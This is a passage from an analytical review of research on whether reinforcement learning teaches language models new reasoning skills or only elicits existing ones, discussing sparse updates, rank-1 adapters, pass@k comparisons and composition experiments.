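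The comparison of training texts also involves different base models, and it separates the causes only if the learning rates match. Because Adam rescales gradients, a small gradient doesn't by itself produce a small update. Familiar text could still reduce the change if its gradients often switch sign, so that the updates cancel.

Miahi and Belilovsky think the learning rate is the main reason most values stay unchanged. In their experiments, a rate above about 0.000005 made reinforcement learning unstable, so developers who keep the rate low enough to avoid instability also get updates that are mostly too small to change values stored in bf16. Training on answers from a version of the model up to 31 updates old only slightly lowered the share of values unchanged per update, which stayed above 98.5%. But such answers are still close to what the current model would write, so this is a weak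 test of whether the training text affects that share.

The learning rates alone would account for some of the difference between Shi's two copies, even if the training text had no effect. Each copy was trained on one pass through 47,000 problems in batches of 128, or about 367 updates if each batch produced one. The reinforcement learning run used a learning rate of 0.000001, so a weight near 0.02 could move by about 0.00037 in total, or three bf16 steps. The SFT run used a learning rate of 0.00005, so the same weight could move by about 0.018, nearly its own size.

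The evidence is stronger for the learning rate than for the training text, because most of the sparsity disappeared when Zhu's team changed the learning rate within reinforcement learning. The training text probably also contributes, by affecting how consistently the updates point in one direction. An experiment could measure the two contributions by running SFT on a teacher's solutions and on the model's own solutions, each at both learning rates and for the same number of updates.

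Longer training also leaves fewer parameters unchanged. Wu and colleagues trained two models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, using PPO and found that the unchanged share gradually fell while accuracy went up and down. Mukherjee and colleagues had seen a similar fall in a PRIME run, but it seemed to level off at around 80%. The share can fall well below that with much longer training. In Zhu's data, only 36% and 38% of parameters were unchanged in two models from a project that trained for more than 3,000 steps on mathematics, code and other tasks. In three other models with the same starting point, 46–54% were unchanged.

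The contrast between the two methods also has exceptions. Wu's list includes an SFT model with 60.4% of its parameters unchanged and an RL-trained model with 46.5% unchanged. A low number of changed parameters therefore partly results from low learning rates and limited training, and is not a fixed property of learning from rewards.

### Training with one direction or one constant vector

Limiting how much training can change is a better way to find out how many changes were necessary than counting the parameters that changed. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this by freezing a weight matrix and training a small addition to it. At rank 1, the addition is the product of two vectors, $uv^\top$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA then trains 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.05%.

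In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward and colleagues report that rank-1 adapters recovered 73–90% of reasoning performance. They trained the adapters to imitate written reasoning, so the result is indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. The percentage also overstates how much of the improvement the adapters recovered if it is a share of the final score rather than of the gain. For example, if the starting model scores 50 and the fully trained one scores 80, an adapter that reaches 80% of the final score gets 64, which recovers only 14 of the 30 points gained.

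Zhu and colleagues cite a report by John Schulman and the company Thinking Machines Lab that found that, in reinforcement learning, training rank-1 adapters can match training all the weights. Zhu's team thinks this holds at least for short runs. The adapter can make the small changes outside the principal directions that reinforcement learning would make anyway, while the frozen weights keep everything else in place.

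Sinii and others restricted training even further, using reinforcement learning to train only constant vectors that the model adds to its activations at every token. This was enough to bring out reasoning. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, one vector per layer amounts to 131,072 numbers, or about 0.0016% of the model's parameters.

Adding the same vector on every problem can still change the model's response to some problems more than others, because it shifts the point at which later units become active. Suppose a unit is active when its input exceeds 1. If the vector adds 0.8 to that input, the unit will be active whenever the original input exceeds 0.2. If the unit causes the model to break a problem into parts, the model will do so more often, but still only on problems that show some sign of needing it.

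This supports elicitation more strongly than a count of unchanged weights does. Most of what the model needs to solve different problems must come from weights that training did not change. It also fits the first version of Venhoff's hybrid, in which a general vector produced most of the gain.

### How an update can have full rank when one direction is enough

Mukherjee's finding of almost full rank seems to conflict with the success of rank-1 adapters. If training uses nearly every available direction, it is hard to see why one should be enough. But rank counts every direction equally, however small its contribution. Compare these two matrices:

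$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.01 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix has rank 1 and the second has full rank, 2. But the second matrix's singular values are about 2.005 and 0.005, so nearly all of its effect is in one direction. A real update could likewise consist of an important change in one direction and tiny changes in thousands of others that hardly affect the model's answers.

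Rounding can even create the extra directions. If one adds a rank-1 update to a large weight matrix and stores the result in bf16, some entries move to a neighbouring value and others stay the same. The difference between the stored matrices is a scattered set of changes that generally has full rank, although the original update had rank 1. A sparse update can also have full rank. For example, a large diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal has full rank, even though almost all its entries are zero.

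Wu and colleagues report a result that could fit this picture. They compared the weight updates of pairs of RL-trained models with the same starting point and found them nearly perpendicular in every layer. They conclude that independent runs find different shortcuts, but two runs could also share a small useful component and differ in a large random one. If the random part of each update is five times as long as the shared part, their cosine similarity is only

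$$\frac{1}{1 + 5^2} \approx 0.04$$

However, Wu's team also averaged the weights of two RL-trained models, and the merged model scored lower on GSM8K than the average of the two. Averaging would keep the changes the two runs shared at full strength and weaken the random ones, so random changes alone would not explain the lower score. At least some of what each run learned was probably useful and specific to that run.

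The success of a rank-1 adapter would show only that a solution of that size exists, not that full training found the same one. To test whether full training relies on one main direction, researchers can keep only the largest component of each matrix's update and measure how much accuracy remains.

### Whether a small change rules out a new skill

The argument from small changes is most convincing when the supposed new skill would require a lot of new information. The reward in reinforcement learning supplies very little. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer, and R1-Zero's training used 512 answers per step for 10,400 steps:

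$$512 \times 10{,}400 \approx 5.3 \text{ million bits}$$

That is less than a megabyte, even though about 94 billion parameters changed. The rewards could not have taught the model a textbook's worth of facts for each area of mathematics, so most of the knowledge in its solutions must have come from pretraining.

But a skill, unlike a store of facts, can take very little information to specify. A chess program that plays against itself may receive only one result per game, but it can learn strategies nobody showed it. Most of what it learns comes from working out which of its own moves led to a win. Reinforcement learning on reasoning could likewise build a procedure from the model's own attempts.

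A tiny change to a network can also change what it computes. Take a unit that receives two signals, $a$ and $b$, each either 0 or 1:

$$\text{ReLU}(a + b - 0.5)$$

This unit is active if either signal is present. Changing one number, the constant, from 0.5 to 1.5 makes it active only if both are present. The construction view is that training builds new procedures from old parts, which requires only that the network combine inputs it already had in a different way, as it does here.

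The size of the change therefore cannot be used to distinguish between selection, repurposing and construction, because a small change could be enough for any of them. Small changes fit elicitation well, but their success is evidence for it only if equally small changes fail to teach skills that the base model clearly lacks.

Researchers could test this with Abdulsalam's symbol puzzles, because they know that no pretraining example showed the shortcuts. They could train a rank-1 adapter, or only constant vectors, on the puzzles. If the model still learned the shortcuts, that would show that a small change can be enough to teach a new skill. If it learned them only when all the weights could change, the success of small adapters in mathematics would be better evidence that mathematical training draws on existing skills.

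Training by imitation can also involve only a small update, which is a problem for the argument that a small update proves training only elicited old abilities. Ward's rank-1 adapters learned by imitation, and Chen's SFT runs measurably changed the links between features while training only 0.37% as many parameters as the model has. The argument would imply that imitation only elicited old abilities in these models too. Venhoff and colleagues claim that distillation adds new mechanisms, so they cannot use the size of the update as proof that reinforcement learning adds none.

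## Whether trained models solve problems their base models cannot

A small change in the weights could build a new skill or only bring out an old one, so researchers also count the problems each model can solve. Trained models do solve some problems that their base models failed in hundreds of attempts. But clear cases are rare in ordinary mathematics, and the problems a model can no longer solve after training often outnumber the ones it newly solves. The best evidence for new skills comes from artificial tasks that combine operations the model can already perform.

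### Counting problems solved in many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts, which equals $1 - (1 - p)^k$ if each answer is correct with probability $p$. A base model that is right 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 0.02 and a pass@256 of about 0.99.

Researchers don't know $p$, so they draw $n$ answers, count the correct ones, $c$, and estimate

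$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. With four answers, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs include the correct answer, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. Putting the observed rate of 1/4 into the first formula would give 0.44, and estimates made this way are too low on average. If $k$ equals $n$, there is only one possible set, so the estimate for a single problem is either 0 or 1. Published curves often end at $k = n$, so their estimates are noisiest at the largest values of $k$, which matter most for claims about new skills.

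A benchmark's pass@k is an average over its problems, so two models' curves can cross as k increases. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 2% of the time, while the trained model solves eight of them 60% of the time and never solves the other two. The trained model leads 48% to 2% with one attempt per problem, but the base model leads 99% to 80% with 256 attempts.

### Where base models overtake

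Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such crossings in almost all their tests. They compared Llama-3.1-8B, three Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using six mathematics benchmarks ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024. The trained models led at small $k$, but the base models overtook them at $k$ in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate problems in mathematics and science, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at $k = 128$. The pattern was similar in programming and in problems with images, though the starting models in those tests had already undergone instruction tuning or distillation.

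The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection, Omni-MATH.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test: pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH-500: pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed, falling by about seven problems on Omni-MATH and rising by five on MATH-500. Pass@256 clearly declined only later. By step 450, with 128 problems per step, the model had seen each training problem about 29 times, so that decline may come partly from repeating a small set of problems rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

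On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model did not.

Yue and colleagues go further and claim that the trained model's solutions already lie within the base model's distribution. To test this, they measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text probable:

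$$\text{PPL} = \left(p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_T\right)^{-1/T}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model assigns to the $t$-th of the text's $T$ tokens, given the problem and the tokens before it.

The base model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as the more probable of its own. But the test used only two problems, and perplexity averages over all tokens. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, a single decisive token with a probability of one in 100,000 raises perplexity by only about 1%, even though the base model would almost never write that solution.

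They also tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose curve stayed clearly above its base model's at every $k$. They concluded that distillation brings in new reasoning patterns from the teacher, which agrees with the distinction Venhoff and colleagues later drew.

### Lucky guesses and unlimited attempts

A wrong argument can end in the right number, and more attempts give it more chances. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed uniformly would be right once in a thousand attempts, which gives

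$$1 - 0.999^{1024} \approx 0.64$$

Random guessing would get about 64% of AIME problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts per problem. Models don't guess uniformly, but one correct answer in that many attempts is still weak evidence that a model can solve the problem.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that seemed easy to guess, they found one for five of the base model's six problems and four of the trained model's six. Programming problems provide a further check because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck. Guessing probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but the AIME checks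 cover very few problems.

The other objection is about the size of $k$. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so with unlimited attempts the base model would eventually produce nearly any solution. Yue and colleagues concede this and reply that 128 or 1,024 attempts are feasible. That is a reasonable standard for practical use, but it concerns only the "sampled" sense of having an ability, so it doesn't settle whether the base model can perform the steps of a solution that it fails to complete.

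### Problems the base model failed 256 times

A model's average score can fall even when it solves new problems, if it loses more problems than it gains. Jinkun Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked gains and losses separately in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes and tested it on 976 others, drawing 256 answers to each.

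The base model failed 265 of these problems in every attempt. After two passes, the trained model solved 70 of the 265 at least once, and at the end of training it solved 38. But by then it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems the base model could solve, a net loss of 114.

Some of the gains are certainly chance. A problem that the base model solves 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of producing no correct answer in 256 attempts, so "never solved" includes problems with a small but real success rate. Chen and colleagues calculate how likely a gain would be if the rate had not changed. Given $c$ correct answers among the 512 from both models, the probability that all of them come from the trained model is

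$$\binom{256}{c} \Big/ \binom{512}{c} \approx \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^c$$

For one correct answer this is 50%, and for five it is about 3%. Only three of the 38 final gains had five or more correct answers, and among hundreds of problems a few would have that many by luck. By comparison, 32 of the lost problems had five or more correct answers from the base model.

The study also found that the trained model solved 68 of the 265 problems at two or more consecutive checkpoints. This is weaker evidence than it seems. If the true success rate on a problem is 0.5% throughout training, the base model has a 28% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and each later checkpoint has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. A better control would be to draw another 256 answers per problem from the base model and count how many of the 265 it solves this time. The study is strong evidence that training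 loses solutions, but only suggestive evidence that it adds them.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) plausibly traces the losses from training to problems that the base model rarely solves. During training, the model writes eight answers per problem. If its success rate on a problem is 2%, all eight are wrong 85% of the time, so training may settle on a wrong approach before the model ever samples a right one. If even one of the eight is right, the estimated success rate is at least 1/8, and at that rate pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 answers is right, is almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can still narrow the range of approaches the model tries.

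So a fall in pass@256 doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new, which weakens the conclusion that Yue and colleagues drew from it.

Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight answers were wrong. DeepSeek's method provides no learning signal in that case, but they gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, which makes it less probable. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. The gain doesn't require a new skill, because making common wrong answers less probable leaves more probability for rare right ones. The base model could also already solve many of these problems occasionally, since a problem it solves 5% of the time will still produce eight wrong answers 66% of the time.

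Their full method gives the most weight to the problems with the fewest successes. It raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30, and raised it by at most 0.4 points on the other three benchmarks. The losses therefore seem avoidable, but the method hardly raised the base model's limit. These results come from only one training run per method.

A larger gain came from adding a teacher's solutions to the training. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared ordinary reinforcement learning with their own method on five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Ordinary training lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, while theirs raised it by 9.8. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve, fine-tuned it on the teacher's solutions,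 and then continued with reinforcement learning. The gain shows that fine-tuning on a few of a teacher's solutions can make more problems usable for reinforcement learning, but it isn't evidence that reinforcement learning finds such solutions by itself.

Longer training may do more. Liu and others' model learned the letter puzzles through prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), and Cai and colleagues cite research in which long, carefully controlled training extended what a model could solve. Yue and colleagues instead saw their models lose some of this ability as training went on, but they trained on a small set of mathematics problems, and a model has more to learn from puzzles of a kind its base model handles badly.

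### Combining known operations

New skills are hard to identify in ordinary mathematics because nobody knows everything the base model saw in pretraining. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using 25 string functions with meaningless names. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses a string, so applying them in that order turns "hello" into "helo" and then "oleh".

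The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to apply each function individually, without seeing its definition. They then used reinforcement learning on nested pairs of functions, rewarding only the final string, and tested the model on combinations of functions that had not appeared in this stage. For comparison, they trained other copies with reinforcement learning on single functions, or with repeated fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to pairs.

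| Second stage of training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on its own correct answers, pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also reached about 15% on problems with four functions. On problems with five, its lead over the starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024, whereas Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook the trained ones as attempts increased. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank with more attempts. Yuan and colleagues argue that new skills don't show up on ordinary benchmarks because the base model can already solve most of the problems given enough attempts.

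A lead that widens with more attempts does not prove that the trained model has a new skill. Suppose the base model succeeds on 0.01% of attempts and the trained model on 1%. The gap between their chances of solving the problem at least once is about one point with a single attempt and about 90 points with 1,024, although the trained model may only perform the same steps more reliably. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes this kind of explanation for reinforcement learning in general. The chance of success falls exponentially with the length of a solution, so practice on solvable problems can bring problems with longer solutions within reach.

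The copy trained on single functions helps to rule this out. It applied single functions with about 90% accuracy but still failed when it had to combine three, so more reliable steps were not enough. Before training on pairs, more than half of the model's answers to three-function problems ignored the nesting altogether. Afterwards, none did, and most of the remaining errors were in applying a single function.

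The fine-tuned copy and the copy trained with reinforcement learning both learned from text the model had written itself, so unfamiliar text can't explain why fine-tuning did worse. Reinforcement learning may have done better because it also uses the wrong answers and generates new answers after every update.

The experiment's main weakness is that it did not start from a plain base model. It started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had probably been trained on ordinary code containing many nested function calls. The first stage then trained it on about 116,000 solutions that each used one function, which could have taught it to stop after one. Reinforcement learning may partly have restored an ability that this stage had suppressed. Giving the original model the definitions of two functions and asking it to apply both would help test this.

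Another experiment by Yuan and colleagues suggests that the model did more than recover a habit specific to strings. They taught a model the basic operations of Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Reinforcement learning on string functions alone then raised its accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%. The same training did not help a model that had not learned the Countdown operations.

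More recent papers agree that practice on combinations matters but disagree about what the model needs beforehand. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of calculations in which each result feeds the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped only if the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without them, it achieved nothing, even though the model could do each part. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues. One possible reason is that Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which the model sometimes got right, whereas a model that always fails on longer chains receives no useful reward. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* likewise finds that reinforcement learning can recombine steps from longer worked solutions, and that such solutions prepare a model better than isolated steps do. Abdulsalam found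 much the same dependence on unbroken runs of steps in symbol puzzles.

In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of separate skills, but the models usually failed on problems that needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems so that the answer to one was needed for the next. Training on joined pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model. Those models could already solve many of the chains, so the result shows better reliability but not necessarily a new skill.

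Trained models also handle some new combinations better than others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) represented Countdown solutions as trees of operations. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with tree shapes that were not in their training data, but some deep, lopsided shapes remained difficult. If the models had learned one general rule for combining operations, the shape should have mattered less.

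### Self-correction before any reinforcement learning

Base models sometimes correct themselves without this training. Yue and colleagues print an answer from the base model Qwen2.5-7B to an AIME problem about a town of 900 people. Of these, 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs, 562 own a garden spade and all 900 own candy hearts. Exactly 437 own two of the things and 234 own three. If $X$ people own all four, then

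$$900 = 195 + 367 + 562 + 900 - 437 - 2 \times 234 - 3X$$

which gives $X = 73$. The model wrote this equation straight away but added the numbers incorrectly and got a negative $X$. It remarked that a number of residents can't be negative and started again. The second attempt led to "900 = 1924", which it also rejected. On the third, it returned to the first equation and got 73.

Here a base model backtracks in response to a real error, without using the word "wait". But it never found its original mistake, which was in the addition. Even in its last attempt, it wrote 1,924 instead of 2,024 for the sum and subtracted 805 instead of 905, and the two errors cancelled out. Yue and colleagues present this as a correct line of reasoning, which shows how hard it is to rule out luck even by reading the solutions. They also chose their examples by hand from 2,048 samples, so this one doesn't show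 how common such corrections are.

Liu and others, who studied the kind of training used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, also argue that reflective behaviour comes from the base model. Gandhi and others link this behaviour to how much a model later gains from reinforcement learning. That is plausible, because training can reward a correction only if the model sometimes makes one. But Yuan and colleagues point out that finding the base model's habits in a trained model doesn't prove that the trained model learned nothing else.

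### Random rewards and the reliance on Qwen

Some of the gain from reinforcement learning doesn't depend on rewarding correct answers. Shao and others trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

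Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so training with them must have changed how the model used what it already knew. Shao and others think this happens because the training objective limits how much an answer's probability can change. This limit can affect likely and unlikely answers differently, and so strengthen a habit the model already has, in this case reasoning in the style of computer code.

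Other researchers suspect that the gains from random rewards come from memorised test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group finds that the limit has too small an effect to matter, and reports gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, partly because the experiments used different prompts.

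Prompts may explain much of the gain from training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen-Math models are so sensitive to prompt format that omitting the usual instruction to box the answer can shift the starting score substantially. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark, and they attribute part of the gain from short training to better presentation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), an OLMo-2 model was trained with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, and the outcome differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came first. An instruction can thus bring out useful behaviour, and even random updates may strengthen it.

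This matters for the internal comparisons because many of them use Qwen models. The four Venhoff pairs whose reasoning model was trained only by reinforcement learning all start from Qwen2.5, as does the model that Du and colleagues studied, and Shi's two main comparisons also use Qwen bases. If random rewards can produce most of a benchmark gain, a feature that grows stronger during training may have nothing to do with learning to answer correctly. The same is true of the part of the gap that a steered hybrid recovers. Shao's numbers don't apply directly to these models, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B had extra training on mathematics and most of the others had not. But Qwen's pretraining could partly explain findings that reinforcement learning brings out abilities the base model already had.

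Researchers could also use random rewards as a control, by training a second copy of the base model with them and comparing it with both the base model and the copy trained with correct rewards. Features that change in both copies can't be specific to learning from correct answers, so features that change only under correct rewards would be better candidates for something learned.

### When behaviour and internals disagree

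Comparing features could miss a skill that a model has gained. Suppose a network has one feature for each of Yuan's string functions, and training teaches it to pass the output of one function to the next. Every feature might look unchanged, even though the model can now solve problems it failed before. The model's circuits would have to differ, but a dictionary of features doesn't describe how features connect.

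*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved a model's behaviour by changing its output probabilities, while its internal representations of arithmetic errors stayed much the same. This is consistent with training that selects among solutions the base model could already produce, but also with training that teaches a new procedure for using an error signal the base model already had.

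Training can also add new features without changing which problems a model solves. When Hu, Ward and colleagues removed the features that made a distilled model hesitate, the model wrote far less, but its accuracy on MATH-500 did not change. Counting such features as new skills would overstate what training added.

To connect the two kinds of evidence, researchers would have to compare the models' internals on problems that the base model never solves. Shi's "generalization-critical" questions come closest, but they are multiple-choice, so a base model that fails once could easily succeed on the next attempt. The 265 problems that Chen and colleagues followed would be a better starting point, after more sampling to remove those the base model can solve. Researchers could then run both models on the trained model's correct solutions, find the steps that the base model considers very unlikely,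 and test whether steering makes it take them. If it does, the base model probably failed because it didn't choose those steps, rather than because it lacked a skill. If no steering works, it becomes more likely, though not certain, that training added a new skill.

For closed models such as o1, only the developer can make this comparison, since even pass@k requires answers from the base model. The public results come from much smaller open models. The largest base model Yue and colleagues compared has 32 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues used one with 7 billion. New skills seem most likely to appear when training is longer and covers many more kinds of task, as a frontier developer's can.
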